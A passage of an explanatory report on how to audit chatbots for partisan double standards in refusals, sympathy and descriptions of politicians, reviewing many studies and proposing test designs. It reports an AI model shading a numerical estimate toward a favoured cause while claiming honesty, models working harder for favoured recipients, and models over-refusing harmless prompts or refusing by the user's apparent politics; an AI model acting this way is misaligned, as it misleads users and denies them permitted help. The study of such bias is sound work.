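The labelling prompts also differed in more than the candidate's name. Cirulli and colleagues showed GPT-4 how to label comments using a sexual insult to Clinton and a coarse, non-sexual insult to Trump. Neither described physical violence, but the Clinton prompt labelled its example as violent, and the researchers describe the Trump prompt as the same except for the name and the insult. These examples may have led GPT-4 to count verbal abuse as violence, and to recognize different kinds of abuse for the two candidates. A better prompt would have used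 the same sentence for both candidates, or no example that named a candidate.

### Changing the user's politics instead

A model's response may depend on who is asking as well as on who is named. Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra (2024) tested this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* by giving GPT-3.5 short introductions from users with different identities. The model was more likely to refuse to argue for a political position that the user seemed likely to oppose. Even the user's favorite football team could change the refusal rate, apparently because the model associated some teams' fans with conservative politics.

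More recent models can also treat users differently, though not always in the same way. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked about political topics. For the Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with ideology and race, compared with 2 to 6 points for the other traits. The models declined the same questions more often when the user seemed conservative.

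The topic of a request could affect refusals far more than who the user was. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the requests about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. An audit that paired Democratic users with one topic and Republican users with another could easily mistake this difference for political bias.

A user's politics could also create a false party gap between targets. Suppose a model is reluctant to write violent jokes that it thinks the user would dislike, and refuses at these rates (all invented):

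| User | Joke about a Democrat | Joke about a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 80% | 60% |
| Republican | 60% | 80% |

Averaged over both users, the refusal rate is 70% for each target, so the model doesn't favor either party overall. But if the prompt doesn't state the user's party, the model may assume that the user is a Democrat, as earlier research on audits suggests. The tester would then find refusal rates of 80% for the Democratic target and 60% for the Republican, and conclude that the model protects Democrats. Stating the user's party and testing all four combinations of user and target would reveal the mistake.

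How the tester scores refusals matters here too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures *mirroring*, the tendency of a model's opinions to move towards the user's. Its main analysis excludes refusals, while an alternative analysis scores each one as 5, the midpoint of the scale. The argument for the alternative is that a user who gets a both-sides answer takes away a centrist message.

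Suppose a model gives conservative users an answer scored 8 half the time and refuses the other half. Leaving out the refusals gives an average of 8, and scoring them as a centrist 5 gives 6.5. Neither average shows how often the model refused. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* therefore also calculates *refusal mirroring*, which measures how the chance of a refusal changes with the user's identity. This measure is more useful than an opinion score for violent requests, because refusing to write a threat isn't a centrist answer.

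### The developers' own paired tests

AI companies also run paired tests of political bias. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposing viewpoints on the same topic, such as one for an argument supporting one party's healthcare policy and one for an argument supporting the other's. Most of the requests were for essays, analysis or opinions, but some were for humor.

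Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, how often a model raised opposing views, and how often it refused. On the first measure, *even-handedness*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own model to judge competitors, but that model scored two of them above both Claude models, and Anthropic released the prompts so that others could repeat the test.

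For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI instead wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranged from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. A model then scored the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

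OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models, and that charged liberal questions pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it doesn't measure the rate of bias in political conversations or in conversations about violence.

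Anthropic's measures have since become a common yardstick. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applied even-handedness, refusals and opposing perspectives to newer models in May 2026, with these results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Raises opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
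| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Grok's score is far below the 96% Anthropic had reported for Grok 4. The model had changed and the requests may have too, so the two scores don't show how much less even-handed Grok became.

Refusals can explain less than half of Grok's poor result. If even-handedness is the share of pairs that a model treats alike, Grok treated 47% of pairs unevenly. It refused 10% of requests, and each pair contains two requests, so refusals can have affected at most 20% of pairs. In at least 27% of pairs, Grok answered both requests but gave one side a better answer. An audit of violent requests that recorded only refusals would miss this kind of difference, such as a vicious verse about one politician and a feeble one about the other.

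*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also shows that developers can reduce uneven treatment. Training a model to respond consistently to paired political requests raised its even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4% to zero. Zero refusals is a good result for essays about healthcare but would be dangerous for threats, so anyone extending this scoring to violent requests would first have to decide which ones a model ought to refuse.

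Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests mainly change the viewpoint of a request, so a model could pass both and still react differently to two politicians' names. Neither test was designed to measure responses to violent requests about rival politicians, but the measure of opposing views would be useful in a test that was. For example, a model asked to argue that violence against a politician is justified might comply for both parties' leaders but add objections for only one, a difference that a refusal rate would not show.

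## Tests of sympathy and of how leaders are valued

Refusal rates are a poor measure of sympathy because a model has little reason to refuse to write a condolence note to a murdered politician's family. If a model treats two victims differently, the difference is more likely to be in what it writes.

Melissa Hortman and Charlie Kirk are the obvious recent pair to compare in a test of sympathy. In June 2025 a gunman killed Hortman, the leading Democrat in Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband at their home. In September a gunman killed Kirk, founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, at a public event in Utah. A limited search found no published test that uses both names in the same request for sympathy. The nearest controlled evidence comes from tests in which models judge sentences about politicians, rate world leaders or choose whose lives to save.

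### Turning sympathy into numbers

A tester could score four parts of sympathy separately, for example like this:

| Measure | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Condolence | A short note to the victim's family | 0 for no sorrow, 1 for stock phrases only, 2 for something kind about the person |
| Condemnation of the attacker | Whether the killing was wrong, and why | 0 for no condemnation, 1 for condemnation with a "but" about the victim, 2 for condemnation without one |
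| Added criticism | The same note to the family | Number of negative remarks about the victim |
| Tribute | A 200-word tribute for a memorial service | Written in full, written with a disclaimer, or refused |

Adding these measures together would hide cases where a model writes warmly about both victims but mentions the "divisive views" of only one. Length is an unreliable extra measure because a model's training data probably contains more about Kirk than about a state legislator, and the model may write more about him for that reason alone.

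Criticism is the hardest part to score. Kirk's admirers might themselves write "He opposed gun control," so the judge needs separate labels for stating a position and disparaging it. A condolence note is a better template than an obituary, because an accurate obituary of Kirk, who made his name in public arguments, would cover controversies.

The two victims also differ in that Hortman was a sitting legislator and Kirk never held office. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026), a study of how people discussed political killings online, calls Kirk a "partisan victim" and contrasts him with a "civic victim", Samuel Paty, a French teacher beheaded in 2020 over a lesson on free expression. Hortman is arguably closer to Paty, so swapping her name for Kirk's changes the kind of victim as well as the party. Get-well messages to Giffords and Scalise, who both survived shootings, would be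 a useful second comparison.

A model's knowledge cutoff could produce a gap by itself. A model whose training data ended in July 2025 might know about Hortman's murder but not Kirk's, and could tell the user that Kirk is alive. The template should therefore state when and how each victim died.

### Judging sentences about politicians

Elbouanani and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They put politicians' names into sentences from European news outlets, and the models labelled each sentence's attitude to the named politician as negative, neutral or positive.

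To choose the names, the researchers counted how often news articles mentioned politicians, kept the most prominent, and balanced them by country and political position. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Aya Expanse, Mistral 7B, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen, in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In total, the models produced nearly 25 million labels. For each sentence, they measured how much the labels varied from name to name:

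H = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of names that received a given label, and the sum covers all three labels. H is zero when every name received the same label and is largest when the three labels were equally common. Every combination of model and language showed some variation.

Such variation is evidence of bias only if the sentence makes sense with any name in it. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore rejected sentences that mentioned an event or role specific to one person. They rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats because a foreign politician couldn't form a coalition with a German party. They also checked any other people mentioned in each sentence, and rejected a sentence about "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and the French president Nicolas Sarkozy.

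Some of the sentences they accepted are still doubtful. In one, a journalist says José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the president of Uzbekistan will damage the EU's reputation on human rights. Barroso was president of the European Commission, so the sentence makes little sense with Trump's name in place of his.

The screening also makes the study less informative about sympathy. A politician's murder is an event specific to that politician, so a sentence about it would normally fail the first check.

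The models favored politicians on the left and in the center over those on the right and far right. This preference was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other languages, and in larger models. Trump averaged −0.23 and Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, −0.28, while Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former Labour prime minister, averaged +0.12. If the labels count as −1, 0 and 1, Trump's score is equivalent to his name lowering the label of 23 in every 100 sentences by one step.

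The pattern wasn't a smooth slope from left to right. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini favored far-right politicians over right-wing ones. (The p-values given for that model in English and Chinese are identical, probably because of a copying error.)

The prompt may have contributed to the main result. It included nine labelled examples, and all three negative ones were about politicians on the right or center-right (one about Le Pen and two about Merkel). One positive example was also about Merkel, but none of the nine named a well-known left-wing politician. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar overall patterns when they changed the answer format, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the examples. Using invented names in the examples would have reduced this risk.

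Even a perfect version of this test would measure only how models read other people's sentences. A model might wrongly label a neutral sentence as hostile to Trump because it has learned that news about him is often hostile. The same model could still write a kind note to his family.

### Rating world leaders

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked models directly for their opinions of six leaders. Over three days in March 2025, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rated each leader from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. Overall, all four models rated Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. Every model except DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping negatively.

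The ratings didn't simply reflect where a model was made or its owner's views. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, but it rated Macron higher still. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very highly at a time when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, was publicly criticizing him.

In the cross-party pair of Biden and Trump, all four models favored Biden. But the questions were about each man's record in office, and many people who would rate a president's environmental policy 1 out of 5 would still be horrified if someone shot him.

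Chang and colleagues also report that favoritism affects how much models agree with misinformation. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favorably to regard a leader, then asked how much the models agreed with false or misleading statements. The more favorable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with flattering statements, such as the claim that Trump didn't lose the 2020 election. The effect was weaker for damaging statements, with GPT-4o's agreement changing much less and DeepSeek's hardly changing for Macron and Xi.

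The prompt told the models which attitude to take, so this experiment shows that they can play an admirer or a critic consistently, not that their own ratings of Trump and Biden affect which claims they accept. The statements also differed between leaders, so the results for two leaders aren't directly comparable. A test of the models' own favoritism would assign no attitude and use the same false statement for every leader, for example that the leader had faked an illness to win votes.

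### Choosing whose lives to save

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' values from their choices. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and presented the options in both orders.

They then looked for numbers, called *utilities*, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μx, and its utility varies randomly around that average with variance σx². The chance of choosing x over y is:

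P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84% if the two variances add up to 1. Fitting the utilities means adjusting the averages and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. The fit is poor if a model's choices are circular, meaning that it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular.

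To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives from each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life.

The choices behind such a ratio may be much less extreme than the ratio suggests. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference produces a huge ratio. For example, if a is 0.2 and the variances add up to 1, a model that chooses the Japanese option only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal has an exchange rate of ten to one.

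Mazeika and colleagues also compared the wellbeing of individuals, but the cases they discuss are GPT-4o itself, other AI agents and ordinary people such as a middle-class American. They don't discuss an exchange rate between rival politicians. In another part of the study, a Llama model made choices as Trump, Biden, Bernie Sanders and other politicians. Sanders's simulated choices correlated at 0.13 with Trump's. These choices show the views the model associates with each man, not how much it values his life.

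Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the forced choice may create the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a rating scale. Its answers ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when one was added. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similar problem across 24 models. When the models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, the share of their stated preferences that were neutral ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

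The method Mazeika and colleagues used allows for some indifference. A model that always answers "A" when it has no preference scores 50–50 once each option has appeared first equally often. The ranking of countries is therefore probably a real tendency, though perhaps a slight one. Post-training may also have taught GPT-4o to state that all lives are equal, whatever its other choices imply. But someone who asks for a condolence note isn't making the model choose between two victims, and the model can write equally kind notes for both.

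The rankings may also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift with the context in which a developer deploys them. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o's preferences barely changed with the language, the wording or a long software task placed before the question.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

Later work has reproduced the finding that models choose coherently. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used realistic tasks and again found that more capable models were more coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the finding in seven newer models. Their fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had held back for checking. The choices covered religions, animal species, countries and policies, but not politicians.

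Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three judge models compared the entries without knowing the outcome attached to each. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, entries written after a prompt urging the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it, so the judges could recognize better work.

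One-off choices also don't reliably predict how models behave in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff when answering standard preference questions than when playing against someone.

In other tests, preferences did affect behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The refusal result is more relevant here because a model might also refuse to write a tribute to someone it ranks low.

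In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' values can change their answers without the user being told. In one test, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. The tests involved companies, causes and leisure activities, not politicians, and many of the biases were small.

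These results may differ because of how closely the preferred outcome is tied to the task. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, the sponsor's donation was unrelated to the subject of the essay, whereas in the money transfer, the favored recipient benefited directly from the model's work. A condolence note is more like the transfer because the victim is its subject, so Zhou and Ackerman's null result doesn't rule out a colder note for a politician the model rates poorly. But post-training may make condolences too uniform to show such a difference.

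A tester could check whether low ratings lead to colder notes by asking the same model, in separate chats, to rate politicians and to write to them. Too few politicians have been attacked recently for a reliable correlation, so the tester could begin with get-well notes after a routine operation, which suit almost any living politician and don't require an invented shooting. If low ratings do lead to colder notes, the pattern should appear among Democrats and among Republicans, not only between the parties. The tester could then repeat the test with politicians who survived real attacks to see whether the difference in warmth persists.

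## Fame, news events and training as explanations

A model could refuse requests about one politician more often than requests about another without favoring either one's party. It learns what a name means from the text around it, and some politicians' names appear near reports of violence far more often than others do.

### How a name could trigger a refusal

Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about Trump ducking on stage. In its first stage of training, the model read many reports that put Trump's name close to words such as "gunman" and "rally". Post-training taught it to refuse requests that resemble dangerous ones. The request isn't violent, but the model's association of Trump's name with the shooting in Butler may be enough to make it refuse. It would have no such association if the same joke were about a little-known senator.

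An effect like this would be visible mainly in borderline requests. If Trump's name multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.65, a model that would otherwise refuse a request half the time refuses it 62% of the time. But a refusal rate of 2% rises only to about 3%, and one of 98% to about 99%.

A little-known politician's name can also be more closely associated with violence than a famous one's. Melissa Hortman was little known outside Minnesota before her murder, so much of the text that names her is probably about the shooting. Trump's name appears in many more reports of violence, but also in a vast number of articles about tariffs and elections. A tester who wants to measure salience therefore needs to know how often each politician's name appears and what share of those appearances is near mentions of violence.

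### Evidence that names matter

Researchers measured effects of this kind before chatbots became popular. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. They then ran the comments through a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. The effect of a name is the average change in score:

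effect of name = average of (score with the name − score with the pronoun)

Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to score higher than musicians and athletes. These shifts are small, but they matter if a website removes every comment above a fixed score. Of the comments that the program flagged in at least one version, it flagged roughly 10% to 40% in only one version, depending on the threshold. The name mattered less in comments that were already very toxic.

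Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that some of this sensitivity is correct, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" mean very different things. They also concealed the names in their results, so readers can't check whether Democrats or Republicans scored higher.

*You are grounded!* (2020) found a similar effect in early language models that had no post-training to make them refuse. In several versions of GPT-2, the first names Donald, Hillary and Bernie were among those with the most negative continuations. Those names recall politicians from opposing camps, so prominence in the news is a better explanation than party. However, the test used only first names, so a continuation about "Donald" may not be about Trump.

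The best recent evidence on refusals, which concerns ordinary words, shows that a single word can change whether a model refuses a request even when the word is unrelated to it. *Which Words a Model Fears*, from November 2026, took 130 harmful prompts that eight open models had all answered at least some of the time and added one unrelated harmful word to the end of each. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

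The study reports no results for politicians' names, but it ranks 71,583 common words by how far each pushes a model towards refusing. The list is in lower case and probably includes "trump" and "obama", so anyone could look them up in the tables the researchers released. The result would be hard to interpret, because "trump" is also an ordinary word and because a name added to the end of a prompt is not the target of the request.

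Other results from the study suggest that a name's association with shootings would have a modest effect. Sexual terms and slurs pushed the models towards refusal more strongly than weapon words did. Among 24 harmful words that the researchers examined closely in one model, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" had the weakest effects. A name that recalls a rifle should probably have less effect than the word "rifle".

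The effect of "shoot" also depended on the rest of the prompt. It ranked above 91% of the words on the list in harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse anyway, but above only 25% in harmless prompts that it readily answered. Words for a playful style reduced refusals, and adding "poetic" to harmful prompts cut them by 36 points. An audit that asks for verse may therefore start from a lower refusal rate than one that asks for the same scene in prose.

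### Who receives the threats

Threats on social media give a rough idea of which names appear near violence. In *‘Tick tock traitor’*, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) counted such threats for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. They searched X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and online forums for posts from October 2021 to September 2025 that mentioned any of 26 US officials near a violent word. In a 5% sample of those posts, they used OpenAI's models to identify about 8,500 that threatened an official, wished for their death or used similar language.

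Trump was the target of 47% of these posts. Republicans, including Trump, accounted for 56% and Democrats for 42%, while the other 2% targeted officials from both parties. The list had 13 officials from each party. The 12 Republicans other than Trump accounted for about 9% of the posts, so the 13 Democrats received nearly five times as many threats as those 12 did.

If models refuse more often for names that appear near threats, Trump should get more refusals than almost any Democrat. But a typical Democrat on the list should get more than a typical Republican other than Trump. An audit comparing only Trump and Biden could therefore find a gap that reverses when the tester adds more politicians.

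The knowledge cutoff also matters, because a model with training data up to early 2024 would have learned from a period when the two parties received closer totals of threats. According to Doctor and colleagues, the gap emerged only after the shooting in Butler in July 2024. Between the first and last years of the study, threats against Republicans rose by 364% and threats against Democrats by 124%.

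These figures suggest that a model will treat Trump's name differently from most others, but they don't show whether it will refuse more or less often. The association with threats could make the model refuse more often. But the same posts are also examples of violent writing about Trump, and training on many of them may make a model more likely to produce similar text.

Post-training could make a model either more or less likely to refuse requests about Trump. If developers used real threats as examples of what to refuse, they would have had many about Trump to choose from. But developers who wanted to teach a model that satire of presidents is acceptable might have used him as their main example.

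The figures are also uncertain. The officials were on the list because they had already received credible threats, so they don't represent their parties. ISD counted threats without dividing by how often people mentioned each official. And when the researchers checked the model's labels on 700 posts, they found two false alarms and two missed threats, with an *F1 score* (a measure that combines both kinds of error) of 0.80. Those numbers imply that the model correctly identified only eight threats:

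(2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 2 + 2) = 0.80

The 700 posts therefore contained about ten real threats, too few to measure the error rate precisely. A separate check of 500 violent posts found no notable difference between the parties in how well the model identified the target. Trump's lead is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change who ranked first.

### How descriptions changed during the 2024 election

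News also changes what is written about politicians in ways unrelated to violence. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

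In some questions, the researchers asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "divisive" or "compassionate". They compared answers from before and after Harris's nomination on August 5. Biden's score fell for every adjective except "incompetent". Most of his loss went to Harris on "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", and to Trump on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy".

This doesn't mean that the models began describing Trump as more trustworthy. Cen and colleagues scaled the three candidates' scores to add up to 100, so a fall in Biden's score has to raise someone else's. If a model scores Biden at 40 and Trump and Harris at 30 each, and then stops naming Biden, the other two both rise to 50 even if its answers about them stay the same.

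The researchers warn that they can't attribute the changes to the nomination. Their averages include eight models without internet access, whose answers changed during the campaign even though they could not have retrieved news of the nomination. A shift in GPT-4o's answers in early October coincided with an update, but several Claude and GPT models shifted together on September 3 for no known reason. Someone who looked only at the dates might have attributed these shifts to campaign news.

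The study began ten days after the shooting in Butler, so it can't show the shooting's effect either. Biden had also left the race by then, so even the "before" answers came after both events.

Giving a model access to the news doesn't necessarily correct what it has learned about a name. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* used the same data and found that all nine models it could score overestimated how favorably voters saw Harris. The versions with web search were not consistently more accurate.

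### When the attack happens after the cutoff

If an attack happens after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have learned to associate it with the victim's name, so the salience explanation predicts no change in refusals. But the model may misunderstand requests that mention the attack.

NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) reports that Perplexity's account on X said Charlie Kirk was "still alive" after a gunman killed him in September 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, Grok told users that Kirk was fine and answered a question about whether he could have survived as if it were about a comedy roast. In *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, a forum thread about the Brave browser's assistant, the company said that its version of Claude Sonnet had a cutoff of July 2025. Brave planned to change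 the system prompt as a stopgap, but didn't know why the models were so sure that Kirk was alive.

A cutoff doesn't fully explain such errors, because many chatbots can look up the news. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. *Wired* called this expected behavior for a model with a cutoff of September 2024, but the *Columbia Journalism Review* questioned that explanation.

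If a politician is murdered after a model's training cutoff, the model may write a joke about the murder, treating the scene as fiction, but refuse to write a condolence note on the grounds that the person is alive. A tester who compared this victim with one killed before the cutoff could wrongly conclude that the model was crueler and colder towards the more recent victim's party.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) supplied the missing facts for conversations about the Butler shooting and Kirk's murder, which were too recent for its models to know about. The researchers put a summary of news reports into the system instructions, and for Kirk they also allowed web searches to check facts. In a name-swap audit, the summaries would need to be equally long and graphic for both politicians. Web search is harder to control because each name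 brings up different articles for the model to read.

### What each explanation predicts

Salience is one of several possible causes of a gap, and each of them should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Source of the gap | What a tester should find |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The text from which the model learned | The gap follows how often a name appears near violence, within each party as well as between them |
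| Post-training | Examples of what to refuse, and raters' preferences | The gap appears or grows during post-training, and may follow party even among equally famous politicians |
| System prompts and filters | Instructions and software added around the model | The gap changes when the tester removes them, and can change overnight without a new model |
| Deliberate policy | A company's decision about whom to protect | The gap matches a rule, such as extra protection for sitting presidents, with a sharp difference between people just inside and just outside it |

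These causes can work together. A company has to carry out a policy through post-training, a system prompt or a filter, so evidence of one of these doesn't rule out a deliberate decision. Salience can also lead a model to associate a politician's name with violence, while post-training determines how the model responds to that association.

System prompts and filters are the easiest explanations for the company that runs the chatbot to test, because it can switch them off and repeat the requests. The Oversight Board's test controlled for both, so they probably don't explain why Grok refused violent requests about restrictive countries more often than those about permissive ones.

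### Comparing models before and after post-training

To separate the effects of salience from those of post-training, a tester can compare an assistant with its *base model*, the version before post-training. The tester could give the base model the opening lines of a verse about each politician and measure how often it continues with violence, since base models don't refuse consistently enough to compare refusal rates. If the base model treats two names alike but the assistant refuses for only one, post-training is the likelier cause.

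Nobody appears to have published this test for violent requests. Several studies have compared the two stages on other kinds of bias, with conflicting results about which matters more.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined seven families of open models and found that their preferences between countries mostly appeared or grew in post-training. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers towards the developer's country or region.

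*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) attributes political leanings more to pre-training than to post-training. The base version of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, already leaned the same way on policy as the finished versions, and its positions had a correlation of 0.91 with those in its training documents. Post-training then strengthened its leanings on most issues. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studied bias in general rather than political bias, and found a similar pattern in the same family of models. Its bias measure rose from 17.8% in the base model to 51.5% after the last stage of post-training.

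*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) is the closest comparison for named people. Rozado had models write about 290 public figures and used GPT-4o-mini to rate each text as positive, neutral or negative. Finished chatbots wrote more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Base models leaned the same way, but much less.

Post-training may have added less bias than this comparison suggests. Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which makes their political lean harder to measure. Still, the studies make it likely that both pretraining and post-training affect how a model describes a politician. They don't show which stage would cause a gap in refusals of violent requests.

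### Placebo names and name frequency

Elbouanani and colleagues used placebo names, which removed fame and party together. To isolate the effect of an attack, a tester could give each invented politician a short biography and decide at random whether it includes a past assassination attempt. If mentioning an attempt raises refusals equally for invented Democrats and Republicans, a similar gap between real politicians may be due more to their histories than to their parties. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

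With real politicians, a tester can add salience to the mixed-effects regression used to compare parties:

log(odds of refusal) = baseline + effect of party + a × log(mentions) + b × (share of mentions near violence) + adjustments for politician and template

Fame and violent associations probably explain most of the gap if the effect of party shrinks towards zero once the regression includes the two measures of salience. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar regression on models that had to choose between two names, separating the effect of a name's popularity from those of gender, age, race and the order of the names. Order mattered most, and popularity ranked fourth of the five. Those results concern choices between names, not refusals, and there appears to be no comparable regression for violent requests that name politicians.

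It is difficult to count how often a politician's name appears in the training data of most commercial models, because their developers keep that data secret. A tester could count mentions in news articles instead, or test an open model such as OLMo 3 and count the names in its training data.

Trump is so much more famous and more often threatened than the other politicians that the model's answers about him could alone determine the estimates for *a* and *b*. The tester should therefore fit the regression without him and check whether it predicts the model's refusal rate for him. If the model refuses far more or less often than predicted, something other than ordinary salience is probably affecting its refusals.

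### Versions before and after an attack

A tester can also compare two versions of a model, one with a cutoff before an attack and one with a cutoff after it. Suppose the older version refuses a borderline joke 40% of the time for Trump and 38% for Biden, while the newer one refuses 62% and 45% (all invented). Both rates rose, perhaps because the developer made the newer model stricter in general. Subtracting Biden's increase from Trump's removes that general change:

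(62 − 40) − (45 − 38) = 15 points

The remaining 15 points could be due to the Butler shooting or to anything else that changed for only one of the men. If the newer cutoff is in 2025, Trump has also returned to the presidency. A cutoff between the shooting and the November 2024 election would avoid that problem, but Biden had left the race by then. New versions usually have different post-training as well, which may not affect every name equally.

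Further training two copies of a single open model would give a cleaner result. The tester could train one copy on invented news reports about an invented senator being shot, and the other on equally long reports about the same senator's work on farm policy. Any difference in refusals beyond chance would come from the reports. Neither version of this test seems to have been run on violent requests about politicians, and the MIT study is the nearest substitute.

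### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

Asking a model why it refused is much quicker than running any of these tests, but its answer is also generated text and may not describe what caused the refusal.

*Which Words a Model Fears* tested the effect of adding offensive words to harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. The model then refused far more often, and in 98.6% of those refusals it treated the added word as part of the user's request. Someone who read only the refusals would think the users had made offensive requests.

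In another experiment, the researchers added irrelevant harmful words to other prompts and asked the same model, in a fresh chat, which word didn't belong. For most of the prompts with the word at the end, the model could reliably pick it out, but adding the word still made the model refuse more often.

A politician's name could work in the same way. If Trump's name leads a model to refuse a borderline joke, the model may cite a rule against violence towards public figures, although that rule would cover Biden too. Models cited such rules unevenly in the Oversight Board's test. A tester can still use the stated reason as a hypothesis. If the model says it refused because of a recent attempt on the politician's life, but answers the same request about a politician from the other party who also survived an attempt, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

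## How claims of a double standard have been reported and contested

Most public claims that chatbots treat politicians unequally come from journalists, advocacy groups and users who share screenshots. The best-known cases involve praise, news about real attacks or opinions of politicians, rather than requests for violent text. Only some of the testers kept everything but the name the same.

### The Trump and Biden poems

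The first case to attract wide attention was the request for an admiring poem that AllSides repeated in January 2023. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, a tweet showing that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not Donald Trump received 29 million views. Elon Musk called it "a serious concern".

This was a real swap. AllSides got the same split as the Twitter user, a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden, and reports that the fact-checking site Snopes did too. If the name made no difference, a single pair of tries would split this way at most 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and two pairs in a row would do so at most about 6% of the time. Luck is somewhat more plausible than these figures suggest, because people who got two poems had less reason to publish.

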